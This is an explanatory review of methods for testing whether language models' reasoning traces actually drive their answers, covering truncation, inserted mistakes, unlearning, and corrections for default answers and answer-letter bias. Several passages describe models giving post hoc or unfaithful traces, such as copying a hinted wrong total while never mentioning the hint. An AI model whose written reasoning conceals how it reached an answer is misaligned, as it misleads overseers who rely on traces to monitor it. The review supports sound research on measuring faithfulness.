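# Separating a Model's Default Answers from Its Use of Evidence in Tests of Reasoning

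## What a dependence test measures and how default answers distort it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write out intermediate steps before they answer a question. This text is the reasoning trace, which much of the literature calls a chain of thought. For the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, a typical trace gives the hypotenuse as 13 cm, then adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Writing out the steps often improves the answer. The steps also read like an explanation, and many researchers treat them as one. The triangle example comes from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on such traces. About 22% of the papers based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the trace truthfully records how the model got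 its answer.

Researchers test that assumption by taking a question the model has already answered, changing the trace while holding everything else fixed, and asking for the answer again. If the answer changes, they infer that it depended on the text they changed. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that detect misleading traces, applies the same rule to single steps and treats a step as causally important if altering it changes the final answer. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the answer changes.

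The flip rate can reflect a model's default answer as well as its trace, which weakens the rule. A model still answers when its trace is removed, and it may fall back on a default.

### Cutting, deleting and falsifying the trace

Truncation means cutting the trace at some point and demanding the answer at once. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) split a finished trace into n sentences. For each i from 0 (no trace) to n (the whole trace), they give the model the question and the first i sentences, add the marker that closes its reasoning, and add a phrase that forces an immediate answer. Then they record the answer and its probability. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the biggest jump in one model's confidence from a single added sentence was typically 4.6 times the second biggest, so its confidence in the answer tended to rise abruptly.

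Ablation deletes or blanks part of the trace, such as the sentence about the hypotenuse, and keeps the rest. Corruption replaces steps with wrong ones. A researcher might change the hypotenuse to 16 cm and see whether the model gives a perimeter of 33 cm.

Removing a trace and falsifying it test different things. Truncation tests whether the model needs its trace, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts it, while injected errors test whether a wrong trace constrains what the model writes next. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran both kinds of test on five small models and four two-choice tasks, using questions the models had answered correctly. When an ellipsis replaced the trace, at most 20% of answers flipped in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task. When a misleading trace replaced it, more than half the answers flipped for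 every model on one task, spotting anachronisms, even though the models could do that task about as well without reasoning.

### Priors, default answers and log-odds

A prior is the set of probabilities a model gives to the possible answers before it receives the evidence under test. The default answer is the one it tends to give when that evidence is absent or uninformative. The prior depends on how much of the prompt the researcher leaves in place, so one question has more than one prior. The triangle question, rewritten as multiple choice, shows how these priors differ.

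| What the model receives | Text of the prompt | What its answer probabilities give |
|---|---|---|
| Question and trace | Question: A right triangle has legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. What is its perimeter? (A) 17 cm (B) 30 cm (C) 33 cm (D) 60 cm. Reasoning: The hypotenuse is 13 cm. The perimeter is the sum of all three sides. The answer is ( | The answer with the trace |
| Question without trace | Question: A right triangle has legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. What is its perimeter? (A) 17 cm (B) 30 cm (C) 33 cm (D) 60 cm. The answer is ( | The question-only prior |
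| Format without content | Question: N/A (A) N/A (B) N/A (C) N/A (D) N/A. The answer is ( | The template prior |

The template prior captures habits that have nothing to do with triangles, such as a tendency to answer A. Such habits are well documented. For example, a model asked to label the sentiment of the input "N/A" answers "positive" more often than "negative", and this observation led to a method of calibration with empty inputs. The question-only prior includes those habits and whatever the model can work out from the question without writing anything down. To isolate what the trace contributes, a researcher has to compare the answer with the trace against the question-only prior. A comparison with the template prior would also credit the trace with everything the model could work out from the question alone.

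Log-odds are a better scale for that comparison than raw probabilities, because the same evidence changes a probability by different amounts depending on where it started. If a model gives an answer with probability p, the log-odds of that answer are ln(p / (1 − p)). Under Bayes' rule, a given piece of evidence adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the prior. Suppose a trace adds 3. An answer that started at 70% (log-odds of 0.85) rises to 98%, a gain of 28 percentage points, while one that started at 10% (log-odds of −2.20) rises to 69%, a gain of 59 points.

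Taking logarithms of the probability alone does not solve this. *LIFT* (2025), a method for training models to write more faithful traces, scores truncation at step i by the drop in the answer's log-probability:

log p(answer | question, whole trace) − log p(answer | question, steps before i)

With the numbers above, removing the whole trace would score 0.34 for the answer the model favoured anyway and 1.93 for the other, so the score still depends on the prior. Log-odds express the default as a number that a researcher can subtract, but they have limits. Near 0% or 100% they become enormous, and small errors in a probability produce large differences. A language model also doesn't have to obey Bayes' rule.

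The researcher does this subtraction to measure evidence use, which is the change in the answer probabilities caused by a text's content, beyond what any text in its place would cause. That baseline is needed because deleting a trace removes information and also leaves the model with a prompt that has an unusual structure.

### False dependence and false independence

False dependence occurs when the model's answer changes to a default that any disruption would have produced. For example, a researcher deletes a sentence, sees the answer change from B to the default, A, and concludes that the model relied on that sentence. Deleting an irrelevant sentence of the same length might have caused the same change.

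*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives a clear example from medical imaging. A classifier correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out parts of the scan unrelated to the tumour makes it switch to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. Black patches push this classifier towards "healthy" in general, so the switch does not show that the blacked-out regions were evidence for the tumour. Researchers measure this push by comparing how often the model predicts each class on clean inputs and on inputs with randomly masked parts. If masking were neutral, those frequencies would stay roughly the same.

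Cox and colleagues' results may include a textual case. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, changed 52% of its answers about sports when the ellipsis replaced its trace. Yet when told to answer without reasoning, it got 77.8% of the sports questions right, against 89.0% with reasoning. Even if reasoning corrected all of the 22.2% it missed, those questions would make up only a quarter of its correct answers with reasoning (22.2 / 89.0), so the loss of reasoning alone can hardly explain changes to half of them. The sample was only 50 answers, but chance is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. The ellipsis itself probably disrupted the model's answers, perhaps because the examples earlier in the prompt had real reasoning in its place.

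A model that has stopped processing the question also produces flips. In another experiment, the same researchers added random disturbances to the models' internal activations, and the flip rate generally levelled off near 50%, the rate expected from guessing on a two-choice task with balanced answers. Researchers need to compare a flip rate with that figure before calling it high.

In false independence, the model's default matches the answer the trace led to, so the answer stays the same when the trace is cut, even though the model used it. If a model leans towards B whenever it is unsure, it will still answer B after the triangle trace is truncated, and the researcher will conclude that it did not use the trace. Even without such a bias, an unchanged answer may not show whether the model used a step. Barez and colleagues describe a trace for the square root of 144 from which a researcher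 deletes the step 144 = 12 × 12. The model still answers 12. It may have ignored the step the first time, or it may have used it and then, with the step gone, recalled the answer by another route.

To keep default answers from distorting their results, Scalena and colleagues drop every trace whose question the model answers correctly with no trace, and every trace that raises the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5. In the traces that remain, the correct answer cannot simply be the default. But their findings then cover only questions on which reasoning clearly helped, and not the easy ones, where decorative traces, which don't affect the answer, are most likely.

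### One model, three matching rates

The two errors can occur together in one dataset, and then the average depends on the answer key. Suppose a model is always right with its trace, but without it picks A 70% of the time and B, C and D 10% each, whatever the question. This model depends completely on its trace, because without the trace the question has no influence on the answer.

The model's answers with and without the trace match 70% of the time when the correct answer is A and 10% of the time when it is any other letter. The matching rate for a whole dataset is the average of these rates, weighted by how often each letter is the correct answer.

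| Correct answers in the dataset | Calculation | Matching rate | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly divided among A, B, C and D | 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.1 | 25% | 75% |
| Half A, the rest evenly divided | 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 | 40% | 60% |
| All A | 1 × 0.7 | 70% | 30% |

The model and the way it uses its trace are the same in every row. But a researcher who took a higher matching rate to mean that the trace matters less would conclude that the model depends heavily on its trace in the first dataset and is mostly independent of it in the last.

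The last row is less artificial than it looks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) points out that the correct answer is always A in the validation set of TruthfulQA, a widely used test of truthfulness. The 2023 truncation experiments included TruthfulQA and used the matching rate as a shortcut for comparing models of different sizes.

An even answer key, in which each letter is correct a quarter of the time, helps with the average. A model that ignores the question will match the key 25% of the time however lopsided its preference, because its probabilities of choosing the four letters sum to one and each gets the same weight. Results on single questions are still distorted. In the even dataset, truncation flips 30% of the A answers and 90% of the B answers, so a researcher who classified traces as used or unused by whether the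 answer flipped would mostly be sorting them by letter.

The 70% in the last row could also come from a second model that is always right with its trace but, without it, solves 70% of the questions and misses the rest. The figure would be accurate for that model, because it doesn't need the trace on most questions. Reordering the options would distinguish the two models. Without the trace, the second would choose the correct answer's new letter on the questions it can solve, while the first would still choose A.

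### Dependence, self-consistency and faithfulness

If a test accounts for the model's default answer and the answer still changes when the trace changes, then the answer depends on the trace. Dependence is only part of faithfulness, which is the degree to which the trace reflects the process that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four requirements: the steps must be causally relevant to the answer, the conclusion must depend on them, the trace must include all the critical causes, and the reasoning must be sound.

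Their triangle example shows that an answer can depend on a trace that doesn't disclose where the answer came from. The prompt includes a false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. The model copies 32 into its last step, answers 32 cm and never mentions the hint. Editing that last step might well change the answer, which would correctly show that the answer depends on the text, but the trace still wouldn't reveal the source of the 32. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the same problem as two paths. Information can flow from the prompt through the trace to the answer, or directly from the prompt to the answer. Disturbing the trace shows whether the first path carries information, but not how much flows through the direct path.

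A more radical objection is that such tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that the tests edit a model's input and compare its outputs without examining the computation in between. A model could produce its answers by one internal process and its explanations by another, and the two could still be consistent. Consistent outputs are therefore necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. On this view, passing a test is also provisional, because another edit may expose an inconsistency, and there is no ground truth for faithfulness against which to check the tests.

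The tests' disagreements support the objection. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight existing tests on the same models and data, the scores for one model, LLaMA 2-7b, ranged from 1% to 65% on a single task. GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, almost never changed its answer, however the trace was altered. It therefore scored 0 or 1% on the truncation, filler text and inserted mistake tests, which count a changed answer as a sign of faithfulness, and 98 to 100% on the paraphrasing test, which counts an unchanged answer as one. Since GPT-2 was close to chance on most of the tasks, a fixed default answer is the most likely reason for both the low and the high scores.

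The argument shows that these tests don't justify calling a trace "faithful", but it doesn't refute the narrower causal claim. If a researcher changes the trace, holds the question fixed and rules out the default answer as an explanation, the result shows what influences the model's answers, even though the internal mechanism remains unobserved. Barez and colleagues, who are skeptical of trusting traces, grant that a causal but incomplete trace gives partial transparency, because the steps it shows did contribute to the answer. Controlled tests can also identify which kind of text affects answers. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models partial traces and found that the resulting gains came mainly from relevant content, while context length and a generic reasoning style contributed little.

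### When the default is knowledge

The question-only prior includes both biases and legitimate knowledge. A tendency to choose the letter A is a bias to remove, but the ability to answer correctly that the perimeter is 30 cm without writing out the steps is not a fault. Bentham and colleagues suggest that more capable models may hold in their weights the information a trace would spell out, and can use it unprompted.

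The amount of such knowledge has grown quickly. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff used prompts and output constraints to stop models from writing any reasoning before their answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could answer about half of the questions that take a person roughly three minutes. Some of that is recall, as they acknowledge, and the ban on reasoning may also have held the models back, since models trained to reason seldom have to answer without it. A follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, found that the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 89% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with no written reasoning, compared with 64% for GPT-5.5. On GSM1k, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-6 Astra scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 84%.

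Models often do surprisingly well on multiple-choice tests when they see only the answer options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that some of this success comes from shallow tricks and some from inferring the missing question and solving it. Researchers have usually taken such success as a sign of a flawed test or a cheating model, but it can also reflect skill.

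GPQA Diamond offers four options per question, so a model that relied only on a letter preference would score about 25% on a balanced key. Astra scores 89% from the question alone, so almost all of its question-only prior must come from the questions' content. If truncating its traces on this benchmark flips few answers, the sensible reading is that Astra can answer those questions without them. It would still be unclear whether Astra uses a trace once it has written one, since the small models could spot anachronisms unaided and still followed a misleading trace.

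## Cutting the reasoning short and correcting for answer-letter bias

The truncation test took its present form in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023). The models they tested are out of date, but other researchers still use their tests and scores. The truncation score did not correct for default answers, and Bentham and colleagues proposed a correction a year later. It removes much of the effect of letter preferences, but it also makes the score depend on the model's accuracy. Subtracting the agreement expected by chance works better, though it also has problems.

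### The 2023 tests

Lanham and colleagues gave a 175-billion-parameter chat model questions from eight multiple-choice benchmarks and sampled 100 reasoning traces per question. The traces averaged four sentences, and the researchers cut each one after every sentence, starting with an empty trace. After each cut, they asked the model for the single most likely answer, supplied the opening words of its reply, and recorded its probabilities for the answer letters. They then measured how often the cut trace led to the same answer as the whole one.

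If a researcher plots that share against the fraction of the trace kept, the curve ends at 100%. The score is the area over the curve, up to the 100% line. Suppose the share for a four-sentence trace is 40% with no sentences kept, then rises to 50%, 60%, 80% and 100% as each sentence is added back. The gaps to 100% are 60, 50, 40, 20 and 0 points, so the area is about 0.35. A score near 0 means the model would have given the same answer before writing anything. Lanham and colleagues called such reasoning post hoc and took a higher score as a sign of greater faithfulness.

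They also had another model rewrite one sentence of the trace to include an error, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The inserted error changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and answered 4.67%. In another test, they replaced the trace with strings of dots, some as long as the longest trace sampled for the question, to see whether the extra computation alone would help. The dots didn't raise accuracy on any benchmark and slightly lowered it on two.

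The table gives the scores and accuracies they reported. The last column is a calculation from the two accuracies, explained below.

| Benchmark | Truncation score | Added-mistakes score | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Flips expected from accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% | 78% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% | 71% |
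| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% | 49% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% | 58% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% | 30% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% | 20% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% | 8% |

The LogiQA result is puzzling because reasoning raised the model's accuracy by only about 1 point, yet the benchmark has the second-highest truncation score. On HellaSwag, reasoning lowered the model's accuracy, but the truncation score is still higher than on four benchmarks where reasoning helped. Lanham and colleagues concluded that reasoning may be faithful even when it doesn't improve performance. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for a related measure, the share of questions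 on which a model is already confident of its answer halfway through the trace. Across 14 cases, that share had no significant correlation with how much the reasoning helped (−0.12), although 14 cases are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

### What default answers could explain

Suppose the answers with and without reasoning had nothing in common except their accuracies, a and b, and the model spread its errors evenly over the wrong options. With k options, the two answers would match at this rate:

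expected match = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)

The first term is the chance that both answers are right, and the second is the chance that both are the same wrong option. For LogiQA the formula gives 0.42 × 0.43 + 0.58 × 0.57 / 3 = 0.29, so 71% of answers would flip. The last column of the table applies the formula to every benchmark, with five options for AQuA and four for the rest.

These expected flip rates put the benchmarks in nearly the same order as the truncation scores, with only TruthfulQA clearly out of place. The ranking of benchmarks therefore mostly reflects how often the model was right, rather than how faithful its reasoning was. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, makes the same point about agreement in general: two observers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of items even if they answer independently.

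This also explains the LogiQA result. The model got more than half the questions wrong with or without reasoning, and two sets of mostly wrong answers can differ on many questions. Reasoning can change many answers without improving accuracy if as many go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. It is unclear whether the content of the traces changed those answers. When a model is unsure, several options are nearly tied, and almost any text might change which one it picks.

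At the low end, ARC Easy's score of 0.02 reflects default answers based on knowledge, since the model got 96% of questions right without reasoning. As with GPT-6 Astra on GPQA Diamond, the low score shows that the model didn't need its reasoning traces, but not whether it used them.

The added-mistakes scores have a different gap, which is that some answers would have changed even without an inserted error, because the model rewrote the rest of the trace with random sampling. Lanham and colleagues plotted a baseline of this kind for a separate test, in which a model reworded the trace, by showing how often two independent traces lead to the same answer by chance. They plotted no such baseline for truncation or added mistakes. The test with dots is safer from letter preferences because it counts correct answers instead of changed ones, and always choosing the same letter can't raise accuracy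 on a balanced key.

Letter preferences could matter most in their comparison of model sizes. To save computation, they replaced the full truncation test with a measure of how often a model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. Across models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, this rate was typically lowest at 13 billion and higher for both smaller and larger models. They concluded that only models "of a certain capability level (but no higher)" seem to reason faithfully on a given task.

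Larger models know more answers without reasoning, which explains the right arm of the V. Knowledge can't explain why the small models' answers also stayed the same, since these models were poor at the tasks and gained little or nothing from reasoning. A model that picks the same letter regardless of the text would produce this pattern. Lanham and colleagues also used addition problems, where the model types a number instead of choosing a letter. On these, the matching rate rose with model size instead of forming a V, and it was higher on easier problems.

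### Shuffling the options

Bentham and colleagues couldn't get access to Anthropic's series of models, so they repeated the size comparison on three open families: Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion parameters), FLAN-T5 with its larger relative FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion), and Pythia DPO (70 million to 2.8 billion). They used the same eight benchmarks and the same matching rate, which they call unfaithfulness. For a dataset D, it is

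M = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[answer without reasoning to x = answer with reasoning to x]

The sum runs over the questions x in D, and the bracket counts 1 when the answers are equal and 0 otherwise. To measure letter preference, they shuffled the options of each question to make a new version, x′, and asked both versions without reasoning:

N = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[letter chosen for x = letter chosen for x′]

The normalised score is M / N. If a model repeats its letter after a shuffle as often as it repeats its answer after reasoning, the score is 1.

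The small Pythia models show why a correction is needed. The smallest gave the same answer with and without reasoning on 99.6% of AQuA questions. That rate fell to 6.7% for the model with 1 billion parameters and rose to 25.6% for the largest, a V-shaped pattern much like the one from 2023. But the smallest model was only guessing. By always choosing A, it scored 100% without reasoning on TruthfulQA, where the correct answer was always A, and 26% after the answers were shuffled.

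Normalising for letter preferences made the V-shaped curve for Pythia much shallower. For Llama 2, the score rose with model size both before and after the correction. So in the open models, the left arm of the V, where the score falls as the smaller models grow, came largely from letter preferences. Bentham and colleagues couldn't check whether Anthropic's small models had the same preferences.

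They also tried a more direct remedy. They showed the options in one order with reasoning and in another order without it, and counted how often the model chose the same option. A habit of choosing a particular letter can then produce a match only by luck. On ARC Challenge, the smallest Pythia model's matching rate fell from 99.8% to 23%, about what guessing would give. The largest Llama 2 model's rate fell only slightly, from 76.8% to 75.2%. Bentham and colleagues preferred the normalised score because the reordered test changes both the order of the options and the presence of reasoning. That is a fair objection, but the reordered test's scale is easy to understand.

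### Two models that never change their answers

The normalised score has no such scale. A model that always answers A on four-option questions always matches itself, so M = 1, and keeps its letter after every shuffle, so N = 1. Its score is 1/1 = 1. A model that is always right, with or without reasoning, also has M = 1. But the correct option keeps its letter after only a quarter of random shuffles, so N = 0.25 and the model's score is 1/0.25 = 4.

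Neither model ever changes an answer, yet one looks four times as unfaithful as the other. A model that guesses evenly at random also scores 1, because M and N are both 0.25. So the normaliser puts models that ignore the question on a common level, as long as reasoning doesn't alter their letter preferences. But it inflates scores above that level for models that follow the content of the options, and these are the accurate models.

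It also measures a model's letter preferences only when the model answers without reasoning, but reasoning can change those preferences. In TruthfulQA's original answer key, the correct answer is always A, so a model's accuracy is how often it answers A. The Pythia model with 1 billion parameters answered A 10% of the time without reasoning and 61% of the time with it. Its answers with and without reasoning matched on only 14% of questions. Much of that apparent dependence on reasoning could be a switch from one preferred letter to another.

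Bentham and colleagues fitted a straight line to accuracy and score across models and benchmarks and reported R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. R² was 0.025 for the raw matching rate and 0.740 for the normalised score. They argued that a measure so strongly correlated with accuracy is too crude to capture faithfulness.

But the denominator could create such a correlation by itself. In a hypothetical group of models that never change an answer, each model knows the answers to some questions and picks A on the rest. With four options and a balanced key, a model with accuracy a has N = 1.25 − a, so its score is 1/(1.25 − a), which rises from 1 at 25% accuracy to 4 at 100%. For six such models with accuracies evenly spaced across that range, R² is 0.85, although all of them have a matching rate of 100%. The rise to 0.740 is therefore weak evidence on its own.

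The paper's appendix shows that the correlation doesn't need the denominator. When the options came in different orders with and without reasoning, and nothing was divided by anything, R² was even higher, at 0.862. The raw figures for Llama 2 point the same way. Across its three models and eight benchmarks, accuracy with reasoning and the raw matching rate have an R² of 0.87. The overall figure of 0.025 was so low because the small Pythia models, all with an accuracy near chance, had matching rates anywhere from about 20% to 100%. Once their letter habits are out of the way, the matching rate follows accuracy, and Bentham and colleagues' doubt about the metric stands. (The FLAN-T5 figures deserve some caution. In one table, three models of very different sizes have identical results on ARC Easy, which looks like a copying error.)

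### Subtracting the expected agreement

Researchers who compare two people's labels have long faced a similar problem, because two labelers who both favour one label will often agree by luck. Their usual remedy is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the expected agreement instead of dividing by it:

kappa = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), for example, two automatic labelers agreed 52% of the time on a two-way choice, and their kappa was 0.00.

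For a reasoning test, the expected match depends on how often the model picks each letter with and without reasoning. Multiplying the two shares for each letter and adding the products gives the rate at which the two sets of answers would match if they were unrelated. The table compares the three scores, assuming four options. The last three rows use the earlier example of a model that depends completely on its trace and picks A 70% of the time without it.

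| Model and answer key | Matching rate | Normalised score | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 100% | 1 | undefined (0/0) |
| Always right, balanced key | 100% | 4 | 1 |
| Guesses evenly | 25% | 1 | 0 |
| Needs its trace, balanced key | 25% | 0.48 | 0 |
| Needs its trace, half the answers are A | 40% | 0.77 | 0 |
| Needs its trace, all answers are A | 70% | 1.35 | 0 |

Kappa is 0 in each of the last three rows, as it should be, because the model's use of its trace is the same in all of them. But the normalised score almost triples as the key changes. Kappa is undefined for the model that always answers A, which is also reasonable, because its answers contain no information about whether it used anything.

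TruthfulQA allows a test on real data because accuracy there shows how often each model answered A. The Pythia model with 160 million parameters answered A 99.9% of the time without reasoning and 67.0% of the time with it, so letter preference alone predicts a match rate of about 66.9%. Bentham and colleagues measured 66.8%. For the 410-million model, the predicted rate is between 80.5% and 80.9%, and the measured rate was 80.7%. Letter preference therefore accounts for practically all of the matches in both models, and kappa is about 0 for each.

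For the other benchmarks, the paper lists accuracies but not letter frequencies, so the next table uses the formula for expected matches from accuracy. It covers Llama 2, with the same option order in both conditions, and leaves out TruthfulQA because its questions vary in their number of options.

| Benchmark | Match, 7B | Match, 13B | Match, 70B | Kappa, 7B | Kappa, 13B | Kappa, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
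| ARC Easy | 76% | 84% | 91% | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| ARC Challenge | 65% | 69% | 77% | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| OpenBookQA | 61% | 66% | 74% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| HellaSwag | 55% | 54% | 66% | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| LogiQA | 51% | 51% | 59% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| MMLU | 59% | 63% | 56% | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| AQuA | 40% | 45% | 37% | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

On the three science benchmarks, the matching rate rises by 12 to 16 points from the smallest model to the largest, while kappa stays flat or falls slightly. Rising accuracy can therefore account for the whole increase in matching. This removes most of the support for the claim that larger Llama 2 models reason less faithfully, which still held after Bentham and colleagues' own correction. Benchmarks also differ less in kappa than in matching rate. The 70B model's matching rate is 91% on ARC Easy and 59% on LogiQA, but its kappa is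 0.41 on one and 0.42 on the other.

This version of kappa works only if the errors are spread fairly evenly over the letters. The smallest Pythia model just repeats a letter on ARC Easy, yet its kappa is 0.99, which is near-perfect agreement. A researcher with access to the answers should use the letter frequencies and preferably also shuffle the options. Contextual calibration measures letter preferences with an empty question and corrects the probabilities themselves.

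Kappa also becomes unstable when the expected match is close to 1. In *Same question, different history* (2026), two models labeled whether an answer erased a people's part in history. They agreed on 97% of answers, but kappa was only 0.60 because the "erasure" label applied to about 5% of answers, which made chance agreement high. On a benchmark where a model is right 96% of the time, kappa depends on a handful of questions.

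Finally, a model tends to get easy questions right with or without reasoning, which pushes kappa above 0 even if the two answers are otherwise unrelated. A kappa of 0.4 therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored its trace on 40% of the questions, or on any particular share of them.

### Knowledge that stays in the weights

Chance correction doesn't address Bentham and colleagues' other worry, that deleting a trace may have no effect when a capable model has the same information in its weights. They suggested altering the weights where a step's content seems to be stored and comparing the effect with that of altering random weights.

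Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. They had four open models, with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, each write a trace for a question. They then briefly trained the model to make one sentence of the trace less probable, a form of unlearning. The training targeted only content words, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, because otherwise the model tended to lose the ability to write out reasoning. It changed only one set of weights in each layer, which earlier work had linked to stored facts. Then they asked the question again, without a trace. They repeated this for every sentence, always starting from the original model, and counted a trace as faithful if unlearning any of its sentences changed the answer.

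They included only questions on which the model had given the same answer with and without reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reuses the method and keeps this restriction. The matching rate would count all of these cases as signs of post hoc reasoning, yet unlearning changed the answer in 22% to 71% of them, depending on the model and dataset. Unlearning changed more answers than inserting a mistake into the trace did in 12 of the 16 pairings of model and dataset. For Llama 3 8B on ARC Challenge, unlearning changed 40% of answers and inserting a mistake changed 16%.

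The unlearned models also reasoned differently in new traces. Where the answer had changed both with and without reasoning, another language model classified 67% to 94% of the new traces as supporting a different answer from the old ones. So a model can answer without its trace and still rely on the knowledge that the trace expresses. These results don't show that the model read the text, since the trace was absent when it answered.

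Default answers can distort this test too, because a model damaged by unlearning may fall back on one. When Tutek and colleagues checked for damage, MMLU scores dropped by at most 0.3 points, and 95% to 99.5% of answers to 20 other questions from the same dataset stayed the same. But each trace had about five sentences, and one flip was enough to count it as faithful, so small rates of accidental change add up. For Llama 3 8B on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, 4.3% of unrelated answers changed per unlearned sentence. Over five sentences, that could flip about 20% of answers by accident if the changes were independent, compared with a measured rate of 31%. For Llama 3.2 3B on OpenBookQA, the same calculation gives 18%, compared with 69% measured. Damage might explain much of the StrategyQA result, but it can hardly explain the OpenBookQA one. Unlearning an irrelevant sentence and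 asking the same question again would show how often damage alone flips the answer.

An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret, because the unlearning may have failed or the model may have had another way to reach the answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound on faithfulness. They chose verbal tasks because facts are easier to unlearn than arithmetic, so the method provides little evidence about mathematical traces.

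### Uncorrected scores in 2026

In 2026, researchers were still using the 2023 scores without a correction. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, gave 100 school mathematics problems to four models and then asked for only the numerical answer. A trace counted as faithful if the two answers differed. With one trace per problem, GPT-5.2 scored 0.54, DeepSeek-v3.2 0.44, Claude Opus 4.5 0.27 and Gemini-3-flash 0.26.

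The score here depends on knowledge, though not on letter preference. With reasoning, DeepSeek was right on 98% of the problems, so its answers with and without reasoning could rarely match unless both were right. A score of 0.44 therefore means that it solved between 54% and 58% of the problems without reasoning. For a model this accurate, the "faithfulness" score is almost exactly its error rate without reasoning.

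Mehta also reports that Claude's score rose from 0.27 to 0.89 when it wrote five traces per problem instead of one, and suggests that the model was overthinking. But the score is an average over single traces, and drawing more of them with the same prompt shouldn't change the average much. A measurement fault, such as failing to extract some answers, seems more likely.

*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the truncation score as one of four measures of faithfulness. Before any special training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.03 on ARC Easy, where it was 92% accurate, and 0.30 on LogiQA, where it was 45% accurate. The highest score among the three models without special training was 0.57, from a model that was 26% accurate on LogiQA, where guessing among the four options would average 25%. Across these three models and four benchmarks, accuracy accounts for 90% of the variation in the truncation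 score.

To make models depend more on their traces, Wang and colleagues combined special training with a mask that hides the question, but not the options, while the model writes its final answer. For Llama on ARC Easy, the truncation score rose from 0.03 to 0.28 with no loss of accuracy, so accuracy can't explain the change. The mask produced nearly all of the increase, since it raised the score to 0.27 on its own, while the training alone raised it to only 0.04. A model that can't see the question has little information left once its trace is removed, and it may guess among the options. The higher score therefore confirms that the mask works, but it doesn't show that the model has become more likely to follow its reasoning when it can see the question.

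Their results also depended heavily on how the trace was removed. Qwen3-8B changed 54% of its ARC Easy answers when dots replaced the trace, but its truncation score was only 0.02. The model could answer without its trace, so the dots themselves must have disrupted it. Later controls with filler text address this problem.

Wang and colleagues justify their choice of tests by citing *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), which ranked truncation and filler text among the most reliable metrics. That study edits models so that the reason for an answer is known, then checks how often a metric scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. Doing well on this test supports using a metric to compare two explanations of the same answer, but not to compare scores across benchmarks or models whose accuracies differ.

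Comparisons at equal accuracy are easier to trust. In an early example, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used Lanham and colleagues' tests to compare ordinary traces with traces made up of subquestions and their answers. Accuracy was almost identical, at 86.0% and 85.6%. Sensitivity to truncation was also nearly the same, at 10.8 and 11.7 on a scale of 100, but sensitivity to inserted mistakes rose from 9.6 to 28.7. Since the model, the questions and the accuracy were all about the same, a difference in default answers is unlikely to explain the increase.

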